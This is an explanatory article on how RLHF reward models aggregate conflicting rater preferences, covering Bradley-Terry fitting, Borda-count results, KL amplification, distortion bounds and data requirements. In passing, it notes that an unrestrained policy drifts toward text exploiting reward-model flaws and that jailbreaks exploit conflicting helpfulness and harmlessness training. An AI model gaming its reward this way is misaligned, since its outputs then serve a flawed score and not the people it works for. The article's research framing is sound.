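# Learning hidden preferences from human feedback data in RLHF

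## How RLHF learns from comparisons and where hidden preferences enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for behaviour that people recognise easily but nobody can write down as a formula, such as answering an open question helpfully. Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it on language models for narrow tasks such as summarising text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied it to a broad mix of requests from customers. Raters preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

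The judgements are usually comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is far easier than writing a good response from scratch. However, a comparison records only the choice, not the reason for it. Developers normally pool the choices of many raters and fit one model to all of them, including choices from raters who disagree with each other or were following different instructions.

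### From a prompt to a trained policy

The process starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers written by people. Given a prompt, this model produces two or more responses. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. One response is the single word "Paris", and the other adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, uses almost the same pair, and its imagined rater picks the longer answer. Some real users also want that detail, but many would pick the shorter response because they want only the answer.

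For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the training set for this step covered about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields a comparison for every pair of responses, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Other interfaces ask how much better the chosen response is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but according to Lambert the developers still reduced each answer to a binary label before training. A slight preference for a longer response therefore produced the same label as a strong one. Companies also collect comparisons from AI models instead of people, but the proportion of each in the latest systems is not public.

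Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers often build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which would normally predict the next word, with one that outputs the score. To fit it they need some rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The chance that a rater chooses A is then

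P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. With equal scores the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting runs this in reverse: training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 73 out of 100 raters chose the longer answer about Paris, the best fit puts it about one point above the shorter one.

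The formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so comparisons can reveal only gaps. Scores of 4 and 3 fit the data as well as 104 and 103. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to the scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training should arrive at. An answer about Paris that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer to a different prompt, about tax law, that scores 2. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero, which left the gaps unchanged.

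In the last step the language model itself, now called the policy, goes through further training to earn high scores. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. They maximise

average score − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the reference model is usually the fine-tuned model from the start, the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The price is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people. A policy under no restraint tends to drift into odd text that scores well through some flaw in the reward model, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain.

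In theory, this objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(score / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the long Paris answer scores one point higher than the short one, its probability relative to the short one's rises by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that mistakes in combining people's preferences can look minor in the reward model and then become large in the policy.

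Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It uses that exact solution to replace each score in the Bradley-Terry formula with a ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO still assumes that each response has one underlying score for everybody, so it has the same problem with hidden preferences.

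### Hidden context

The Bradley-Terry model attributes any split among raters to chance. It assumes that all raters share the same scores and that each choice is a noisy reading of them, which Halpern and colleagues describe as treating raters as interchangeable. Under this assumption, if 73 of 100 raters choose the long answer, each had a 73% chance of choosing it. But the same count would come from 73 people who always want detail and 27 who never do. The pooled comparisons are identical, so the reward model gives the same one-point gap in both cases, even though serving the two populations well would take quite different behaviour.

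Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave the general problem a name. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. In their notation a response a has a utility u(a, z), where z stands for everything hidden, and the data contain only choices averaged over all the values of z that happened to occur. They illustrate it with an imaginary college-admissions chatbot. Most of its customers come from well-off families and mark down answers that mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little and badly hurts the students who needed to hear about it. Nothing in the data marks which raters were poor. (The averaging follows a definite rule, a voting method called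 the Borda count, which the next section works through.)

Their paper sorts hidden context into four sources. The most obvious is differences between raters. Even in InstructGPT's small team, whose members had passed a screening test and worked from common instructions, two raters agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. That figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from taste and how much from carelessness, but it does show that disagreement is common in the data.

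Raters may also be answering different questions. In one part of Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one. Training on both parts together without labeling them hides which instruction the raters followed. Instructions can also change within a single project. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In the Paris case, the equivalent would be telling one batch of raters to be thorough and another to be concise. Their choices would seem to reflect different tastes even if they all had the same taste.

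A third source is information that the rater had but the reward model did not receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of preferences that vary with the day of the week or the month when the reward model's input doesn't include the date. Similarly, the same person given the same instruction may prefer a one-word answer when rating on a phone between errands and a long answer when rating at a desk that evening.

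Human comparisons also contain errors and inconsistencies. A little random noise does no great harm, since the Bradley-Terry model assumes it, but some evidence suggests that the actual noise is substantial and not purely random. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare chatbot responses and then justify their choices. On four trials per person, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many explained the merits of the response they had just rejected. Missing a swap on a later page does not prove that the original choice was arbitrary, and 50 people is a small sample. Still, the same participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so many of them probably weren't strongly committed to their choices.

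Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two existing feedback datasets. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. So the inconsistent raters' answers were not scattered evenly around everyone else's view. Removing these raters may also have changed the mix of people who remained, in which case some of the shift is ordinary disagreement. The paper also argues that some responses express no preference at all, in which case there is no hidden preference for any method to recover. For example, people asked to rate a routine greeting will give a number because the form requires one.

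### Dimensions and weights

A latent preference is one that nobody recorded and that has to be inferred from choices. The term covers two unknowns. The first is the set of preference dimensions, which are the ways responses differ that raters may care about, such as level of detail or warmth of tone. The second is each rater's weights, which are how much the rater cares about each dimension and in which direction.

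The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. A rater's score for a response is the rater's weight on detail times the amount of detail, plus the weight on warmth times the amount of warmth, and so on. In a made-up example with two raters, Ana's weights are 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth. Ben's are −0.5 for detail, since he finds it a nuisance, and 0.5 for warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Ana's score | Ben's score |
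|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and plain | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Short and friendly | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Ana's gap is 1.5 in favour of the long response, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 82% chance that she picks it. Ben's gap is the same size in favour of the other response, so his chance of picking the long one is 18%. They agree on what the two responses are like and on how much warmth is worth, and differ only in the weight they give to one other feature.

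A standard reward model can have the same form, with one set of weights for everybody. Liu and colleagues describe it as a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text, and they also cover newer designs in which the weights depend on information about the rater. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open language model, computes 4,096 of these features per text, and none comes with a name like "detail". Finding dimensions that a person can interpret is therefore a separate task from estimating anyone's weights, and a developer can succeed at one without the other. For example, a developer may know that responses vary in length without knowing which users mind, or have good evidence that Ana and Ben persistently disagree without knowing what they disagree about.

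Differences in raters' reliability, or in how they read the question, can look like differences in weights. Some models represent reliability with a single number per rater that multiplies all the score gaps, so a careful rater has large gaps and predictable choices, while a distracted rater's choices are close to 50/50. If that number is positive, it can explain why Ben chooses at random, but not why he consistently chooses the short answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters may also read "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or practical. A rater who consistently reads it as "informative" makes the same choices as one who strongly prefers detail. If users really differ in taste, it may make sense to give them different answers, but if raters read the question differently, they need better instructions. Researchers disagree about how far comparisons alone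 can settle such questions, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the further possibility that some apparent disagreement comes from forcing people to choose when they had no preference.

### Control and robustness

Researchers who try to recover hidden preferences mostly hope for one of two benefits, the first of which is control. An ordinary reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number, as Lambert says in the lecture, so none of them can be adjusted separately. If detail were an explicit dimension with its own weight, a developer could turn it up for Ana and down for Ben without collecting a new dataset for each. That depends on the recovered dimension being detail itself, rather than something that tends to come with it, and on the trained policy responding when the weight changes.

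The other is robustness, meaning that bad or conflicting feedback should do less damage. Reward models are usually checked by how often they agree with held-out human choices, but this may do little to reveal bad feedback. When Wu deliberately reversed 10% of the training labels, accuracy on that check fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Knowing where the feedback conflicts might help more. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot past its safety training, work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, the two instructions that the HH-RLHF data mix together. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a spread of possible scores, then lowered the scores of responses with a wide spread. This made the reward models much less likely to favour the jailbroken response. The experiment measured only which response the reward model scored higher,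 so a policy trained on those scores would still need its own test.

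## What a single reward model does with conflicting preferences

When raters disagree, a reward model fitted to their pooled choices still ranks the responses in a single order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, it ranks them by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the other options. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rank players from their wins and losses, much as a reward model ranks responses from raters' comparisons.

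### Why the best fit follows the Borda count

Take one prompt with a fixed list of responses, and suppose that raters compare every pair equally often. Write p(A, B) for the share of raters who choose A over B, and σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so that the Bradley-Terry prediction for the same pair is σ(r(A) − r(B)). For each pair, training tries to minimise the penalty

−p(A, B) × ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − p(B, A) × ln σ(r(B) − r(A))

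which is smallest when the predicted share equals the observed one. If the score of A rises a little, this penalty changes at the rate σ(r(A) − r(B)) − p(A, B), the predicted win rate minus the observed one. At the best fit no small change to r(A) can help, so these differences must cancel out over all of A's rivals:

sum over B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = sum over B of p(A, B)

The right-hand side is A's Borda count multiplied by the number of rivals. Adding one half to both sides, as if A had also tied with itself, makes the left-hand side the sum of σ(t − r(C)) over every response C on the list, with t set to r(A). This sum is the same function of t for every response and always rises with t, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

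The fit therefore reproduces each response's total wins but not necessarily its win rate against any particular other response. When no single set of scores fits the raters' choices, the model overestimates some win rates and underestimates others.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate adjustable score for every response. In practice, data are much more limited, with only a few responses per prompt, and one network has to score them all. The theorem is therefore best read as describing the target of the training objective, before any errors from small samples or the network. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, which preserves the order but means the two sums no longer match exactly.

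### When the ranking matches average utility

Suppose each response has a utility for each rater, which is how much it is worth to that person on a shared scale. A natural target for a policy that serves many people is the response with the highest average utility. Each rater's utility for a response is the average over all raters plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order by average utility if the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The distribution must also allow for near-ties, as normal and uniform noise both do. Of two responses, the one with the higher average then beats any third response at least as often as the other does, so it ends up with more wins.

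Careless clicking may come close to satisfying this condition, but differences in taste usually don't. If some people like detail and others dislike it, their deviations from the average are large for long answers and small for short ones. Someone who likes one long answer more than the average person does probably also likes the next one more.

The college-admissions chatbot from the previous section badly violates the condition. Suppose 20% of users gain 10 units from hearing about the Pell Grant, and 80% lose 1 unit because the information clutters their answer. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 on average, compared with 0 for leaving it out. If every user picks the answer that suits them better, the answer with the grant wins 20% of comparisons. With only two answers, the reward model can match that rate exactly, so the score with the grant minus the score without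 it is ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.39. The reward model therefore ranks the answer with lower average utility first, and more data of the same kind would only make the estimate of −1.39 more precise.

This happens because a choice doesn't show how much the chooser cared. A student who needs the grant to afford college gets one vote, the same as a student who would rather skip a paragraph. Siththaranjan and colleagues show more generally that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' personal rankings. A percentile can't exceed 100, however much a person values their favourite response. If a rater's utilities follow a roughly normal distribution, percentile rises with utility along an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

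Noise in people's choices helps a little, because someone with a strong preference chooses more consistently than someone with a weak one. Suppose each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities. The students who need the grant choose it almost every time, and the others now choose it 27% of the time by mistake. The pooled win rate rises to about 41.5% and the score gap shrinks to −0.34, which still has the wrong sign. The formula already gives a choice probability of 99.3% for a utility gap of 5 units, so increasing the gap to 10 adds less than one percentage point.

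That case also shows why no algorithm can fix the problem from pooled comparisons alone. A population in which every user loses 0.34 units from the grant information would produce the same 41.5%. The data would be identical, even though the information helps one population on average and harms the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for users who always choose the better option. In their example, half of the first population gains 3 from a response and half loses 1, while half of the second gains 1 and half loses 3. Both populations split 50/50, although their average gains are +1 and −1. Any procedure that turns the data into scores must give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

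### More than majority rule

It would be easy to conclude that a reward model simply sides with the majority. With two responses it does, but a third can change the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct this case, with users who always choose the option worth more to them:

| Response | Worth to users | Average utility | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6 | 60% |
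| B | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 25% |

Option A has by far the highest average utility, and a 60% majority prefers it to B and to C. But the reward model scores B highest, because B beats C 90% of the time and so wins more comparisons in total than A. If C is removed from the list, the model scores A above B.

So the ranking of A and B depends on what else was on the list. This is a problem for language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. If the list included several versions of C, B would gain several easy wins even though nobody's opinion of A or B had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that standard Bradley-Terry fitting is vulnerable to near-duplicates in this way. They also describe a repair that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, which requires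 someone to choose a measure of similarity.

### Averaging first, amplification afterwards

The reward model is only half of the process. Suppose the prompt has a detailed, a medium and a concise answer. For 55% of raters the order of preference is detailed, medium, concise, and for the other 45% it is the reverse. The detailed answer wins 55% of its comparisons, the medium one 50% and the concise one 45%. By symmetry the fitted scores have the form +x, 0 and −x, and the condition for the detailed answer becomes

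σ(x) + σ(2x) = 0.55 + 0.55

which gives x ≈ 0.13. The scores are about +0.13, 0 and −0.13. These are small gaps, and they are a fair summary of a population that is nearly evenly split. What they leave out is that nobody in it is close to indifferent about the order.

Policy training then reweights the answers by exp(score / β), where β is the KL weight. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the ideal policy is as follows.

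| KL weight β | Detailed | Medium | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 6% | 0.4% |

At a KL weight (β) of 0.05, a 55/45 split among raters produces a policy that gives the detailed answer about 93% of the time and the concise one, the favourite of 45% of raters, about once in 230 responses. The reward model averages the raters' preferences, and policy training then amplifies the result. These steps need different remedies, because a higher β reduces the amplification but can't correct a pair that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. In the Pell Grant case, the chatbot mentions the grant about once in a trillion responses at a β of 0.05 and 20% of the time at a β of 1, when by average utility it should always do so.

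Some of the amplification can happen before the reward model is fitted, because many developers first reduce each pair to a majority verdict, as Halpern and colleagues note. In this example, that would turn every 55/45 split into a unanimous result and remove all evidence of disagreement from the training data. It would also change the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks each option by how many majority contests it wins. Under Copeland, A would beat B in the earlier table.

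*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, a policy trained only to maximize reward will always give the first. The paper also claims that the KL penalty introduces bias even when the reward model describes the raters perfectly. Suppose the reference model already gives the first answer 80% of the time. With a KL weight of 1, the optimal policy gives it 80.6% of the time rather than 51%, because the penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model that hasn't been trained on preferences. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the paper argues that it can't remove it, because the optimal policy is itself biased.

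Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, set so that the ideal policy gives each answer in proportion to exp(score). For the three answers above, the proportions are 38%, 33% and 29%. In tests on two small language models, the method reduced the distance between the policy and the reward model's own preference distribution from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method optimises for almost exactly this measure, so the improvement shows that it works as designed but doesn't show whether users were happier.

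Amplifying the majority preference can satisfy more requests than matching the proportions of users who hold each preference. Suppose 55% of users want a detailed answer and 45% a concise one, and the policy cannot tell them apart. Always giving the detailed answer satisfies 55% of requests. Giving each answer in proportion satisfies 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or about 50.5%. But with amplification, the same 45% of users get the answer they don't want nearly every time. A much narrower lead, or one produced by a few bad labels, would also give almost as lopsided a policy if the KL penalty weight β were low enough.

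### How large the loss can be

The examples so far show that averaging can go wrong, but not how badly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds the loss using a measure from voting theory. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, calculated for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

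In the model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the user chooses A over B with probability σ(η × gap), where the gap is A's utility minus B's and η measures how sharply choices respond to it. If a user picks their least favourite option (utility 0) over their favourite (utility 1) 1% of the time, η is about 4.6. With that value and one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34 when there are many responses to choose from. The proof uses the same weakness as the Pell Grant case. A small minority values one response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority slightly prefers every other response to that one. The group sizes are chosen so that every comparison splits 50/50. The minority's favourite is then worth 2.34 times as much on average as any other response, but the data doesn't distinguish it from the others.

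With no KL limit and independently drawn pairs, RLHF's worst-case distortion is always above 2.34 but cannot exceed the square of that figure, about 5.5. For large η, it is at least roughly η, twice the best achievable. Once the policy must stay close to a reference model, the upper bound no longer holds, and the distortion can grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues build a case with three answers in which nearly all the comparisons involve one popular answer. The reference model almost never produces that answer, so in practice the policy has to choose between the other two. Their scores depend mainly on how often each one beat the popular answer, which rarely happened. A tiny minority that loves one of them is therefore enough to give it the higher score, even though the other is worth far more on average. RLHF's errors can thus favour a minority at everyone else's expense, as well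 as the majority.

That construction needs a large mismatch between the answers raters compared and the answers the reference model produces. When the two match, as they would if developers collected comparisons on the reference model's own output, the true distortion is an open question. If developers draw the paired answers in a correlated way instead of independently, the link with the Borda count no longer holds in general, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can be unlimited.

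Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't fit scores, reaches the 2.34 limit with or without the KL constraint. It looks for a policy whose responses would win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. All of these results concern worst cases in invented populations, and nobody has shown that the populations behind real feedback datasets are nearly as bad. The paper calls high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient", since a policy can have it and still fail a particular group.

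### Unanimous preferences can lose too

If every rater prefers one response to another, the Borda count at least ranks the preferred response higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a reward model can fail to do this when its score is a weighted sum of fixed features, whether it is fitted with Bradley-Terry or any of a broad family of similar methods. The same methods also fail a second test, which requires the fitted ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever some available ranking does. Letting each response take any score doesn't fix this second failure, as the table with A, B and C showed.

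Their proof starts from two groups with opposite rankings, as in the example of the three answers. In a made-up illustration, the detailed, medium and concise answers have 2, 1 and 0 units of detail and 1, 1 and 0 units of warmth. The 55% majority has a weight of 1 on detail and 5 on warmth, and the minority has −1 on detail and 0.5 on warmth, so the groups rank the answers in opposite orders. Both groups like warmth, but the weights that best fit the pooled comparisons are 0.13 for detail and 0 for warmth, because these reproduce the scores of +0.13, 0 and −0.13 up to a constant.

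If we add two more answers, compared only with each other, and one is 0.01 units warmer and 0.01 units less detailed, the fitted model ranks the warmer one lower even if all raters prefer it. The features differ so little that ranking this pair correctly would barely improve the overall fit, and the weights needed to do so would worsen the fit to the other comparisons.

Reward models with millions of trainable parameters have more flexibility to satisfy every rater, though Halpern and colleagues report that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the failure beyond weighted sums. Raters also rarely agree perfectly in real data. Ge and colleagues did find a rule that passes both tests with a weighted-sum model. It builds its ranking from majority contests and requires every unanimous preference to hold. For convenience, they assume that each rater provides a complete ranking, whereas most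 RLHF datasets contain scattered pairwise comparisons.

### The case for averaging

The Borda count can still be a reasonable way to settle disagreements. A single policy that serves everybody and cannot tell users apart must compromise, and Borda tends to choose answers that most people find acceptable. In the earlier table, response B is worth at least 1 to every user, while response A, which wins on average utility, is worth nothing to 40% of them. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot could reasonably prefer B. Halpern and colleagues describe this tendency toward broadly acceptable answers as the rule's characteristic strength, but also give the usual complaint that it favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

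Maximising average utility also has a serious weakness: a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else. Suppose 1% of users would each gain 200 units from a chatbot that endorsed their conspiracy theory, and the other 99% would each lose 1. The average is about +1, so a policy that maximised it would endorse the theory to everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and that Borda's tendency to discount those preferences may be good or bad depending on the case. There is also no agreed way to compare utility between people, and people who knew that intensity counted would have a reason to exaggerate.

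The defence is weaker when the policy could tell users apart. In the Pell Grant case, average utility is 0 if the chatbot never mentions the grant and +1.2 if it always does. If it mentioned the grant only to the students who need it, average utility would be +2 and no group would lose anything.

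## What data is needed to recover hidden preferences

To make a chatbot mention the Pell Grant only to students who need it, a developer first has to discover that such students exist. Pooled choices often can't show this. If each rater gives only one anonymous label, a 50/50 split between answers A and B could mean that every rater chose at random, or that half always prefer A and the other half B.

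Asking each rater to judge the same comparison twice distinguishes random choices from fixed preferences. Raters who choose at random give the same answer both times about half the time, while raters with fixed preferences always do. The developer therefore needs at least some raters to label the same comparison more than once, and a record of which labels came from the same person. Removing rater IDs before releasing a dataset destroys this evidence, even if each rater labelled hundreds of comparisons.

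### Noise, disagreement and indifference

A third population also produces a 50/50 split. Its raters have no preference between A and B, but they must pick one, so they pick at random. Giving raters an option to abstain can distinguish this population from raters whose preferences vary at random from moment to moment, but collecting repeated labels can't.

| Population | Choose A, one label each | Give the same answer twice | Abstain when allowed |
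|---|---|---|---|
| Random preferences | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always A, half always B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* generalises this table with three quantities for each comparison. The direction is the share of raters choosing A minus the share choosing B. Persistent disagreement measures stable differences between raters. It is the variance, across raters, of each rater's chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B, so it is 0 if all raters behave alike and 1 if half always choose A and half always choose B. The third quantity is the share of responses that express no strict preference.

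Anonymous forced choices determine only the direction. If 70% of the choices are A, the direction is 0.4, but persistent disagreement could still vary. It is 0 if every rater chooses A 70% of the time, and 0.84 if 70% of raters always choose A and 30% always choose B. The same 70% could also arise if 40% of raters firmly prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and split evenly. The paper derives the exact range of combinations that fit a given direction, and no algorithm can narrow that range without other data or further assumptions.

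Repeated labels determine persistent disagreement through a simple formula:

persistent disagreement = 2 × (rate at which different raters disagree − rate at which raters disagree with themselves)

InstructGPT's raters disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons. If they also contradicted themselves 27% of the time when shown the same pair again, stable differences between them would explain none of the disagreement. If they contradicted themselves only 10% of the time, average persistent disagreement would be 0.34. An abstain option separately shows how often raters have no preference. Determining persistent disagreement, self-contradiction and lack of preference therefore takes both repeated comparisons and an abstain option.

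The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent draws from the same underlying preference. If a rater remembers the first answer and repeats it, noise will look like a firm preference. A rater who likes short answers on a phone and long ones at a desk will look random if the two labels come from different settings. Persistent disagreement can also reflect different interpretations of the question rather than different tastes. The analysis also assumes that raters with no preference pick either response equally often. If they tend to pick whichever response appears first, anonymous data is even less informative.

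The paper also proposes a rule for acting on the estimates. If more than 15% of responses express no preference, the developer collects richer feedback. Otherwise, the developer personalises if persistent disagreement exceeds 0.15 and treats the disagreement as noise if it doesn't. In the cases the paper simulates, guaranteeing the right action on a single comparison with 95% confidence takes about 36,000 anonymous labels, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 labels with an abstain option. These bounds are very cautious, since 512 anonymous labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough to decide reliably in the simulations. But the simulated data satisfied every assumption, and several hundred labels is still far more than most projects collect for one comparison. Developers therefore have to combine evidence from many prompts, which requires a model of how raters and responses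 vary.

### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the weighted-sum model with a known set of features. They prove that one choice per rater isn't enough to recover how the weights are distributed across the population when each choice is between two responses. In their proof, half of the raters have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite. Every comparison then splits 50/50, however strong the preferences are.

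The problem isn't confined to evenly split populations. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of 1 on detail and 40% have −1. In another population, 20% have a weight of 1 and the other 80% don't care. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same result for both on every pair of answers. Take the detailed, medium and concise answers from the previous section, with 2, 1 and 0 units of detail, and consider only the weight on detail:

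| Population | Detailed over concise, as a pair | Detailed, out of three | Medium, out of three | Concise, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% like detail, 40% dislike it | 58% | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 20% like detail, 80% don't care | 58% | 40% | 32% | 28% |

Offering a medium answer makes it possible to distinguish raters with strong views from raters who don't care. Raters with a strong view in either direction usually prefer one of the extremes, while raters who don't care choose the medium answer a third of the time.

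Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 econometrics paper by Jeremy Fox and others. Under some conditions, if unlimited raters each choose once from three or more responses, their choices determine the whole distribution of weights. The distribution must not have too many extreme weights. The responses must vary in every feature direction, including by small amounts. Raters' weights must also be independent of the prompts and responses they see. Assigning prompts and responses at random ensures this independence, but it may fail when raters write their own prompts, since someone who likes short answers may also ask different questions.

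A full ranking isn't necessary, because the rater only has to name a favourite. Projects that already collect rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, have this information, but lose it if they split each ranking into pairs without recording which pairs belong together. However, the theorem is about recovering the distribution of weights across the population, not the weights of any particular rater. A developer could learn that 40% of raters dislike detail without knowing whether Ben is one of them.

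The "necessity of ternary preferences" in the paper's subtitle holds only when each rater gives very few labels. The paper shows that many varied binary comparisons can reveal one rater's weights, although the number needed grows with the number of features. Its proof covers only one label per rater, but its abstract claims more broadly that binary comparisons fail with "finite user data". Two labels per rater are enough to distinguish the populations in the table, because raters who compare the detailed and concise answers twice repeat their choice 79% of the time in the first population and 56% in the second.

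The experimental support is modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice among short phrases. An algorithm then sorted the raters into types and trained a policy for each type. Offering three phrases instead of two raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. When the true types were known, the trained policies reached 71% to 77%.

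### Data for a single shared policy

Developers need information about individual raters even if they don't want to personalise and only want one policy that does well on average, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

Shirali and colleagues first ask what target such a policy should have. Comparisons reveal only the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to all of one rater type's scores should not change the combined ranking. Suppose response A is worth 4 to Ana's type and 1 to Ben's, while B is worth 2 to both. A rule that protects the worse-off type picks B. Adding 10 to all of Ben's scores leaves his choices unchanged, but the rule now picks A. The average favours A by 0.5 in both cases. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' scores meet this requirement, and they treat the plain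 average as the natural choice.

Weighting everyone equally is still a value judgement, and the paper accepts that a policymaker might give disadvantaged groups more weight. A few people with extreme preferences can also still skew the average. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a preference from how consistently someone chooses, so careful raters will count for more than distracted ones unless the developer corrects for reliability.

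Anonymous labels aren't enough to recover this average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this, and Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to any choice model in which probabilities change smoothly with the score gap. They also showed that no estimator of the usual kind can recover the variance in score gaps across raters from anonymous labels. This limit also applies to the distributional reward models in the next section.

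Their least demanding remedy uses pairs of labels from the same person, which can be for different prompts. A network learns how often one rater's two choices occur together. The method uses this to estimate how much the score gap varies between raters, then corrects DPO for that variation. Suppose half of users gain 2 units from a response and half lose 1, so the average gain is 0.5. Standard DPO would estimate 0.30 from the pooled choices, and the corrected version would estimate about 0.51.

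The correction is an approximation and can fail when disagreements are large. With just two responses, it mainly pushes the estimated gap further from zero, which makes the estimate worse if its sign is already wrong. For the Pell Grant answer, the estimate would move from −0.34 to about −0.55 if training started from equal scores, while the true average is +1.2. With more responses, the correction can change their ranking. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three rater types, DPO favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected version favoured two other responses with higher average reward.

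The most demanding approach requires a rater of every type to label every comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a rater chooses A over B are exp(gap), where the gap is the rater's reward for A minus their reward for B. If one rater of each type judges the pair, the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are the product of the individual odds, or exp(sum of the gaps). We can therefore calculate the average gap by taking the log of these odds and dividing by the number of types. With enough data, a version of DPO trained only on unanimous votes will reach the right policy.

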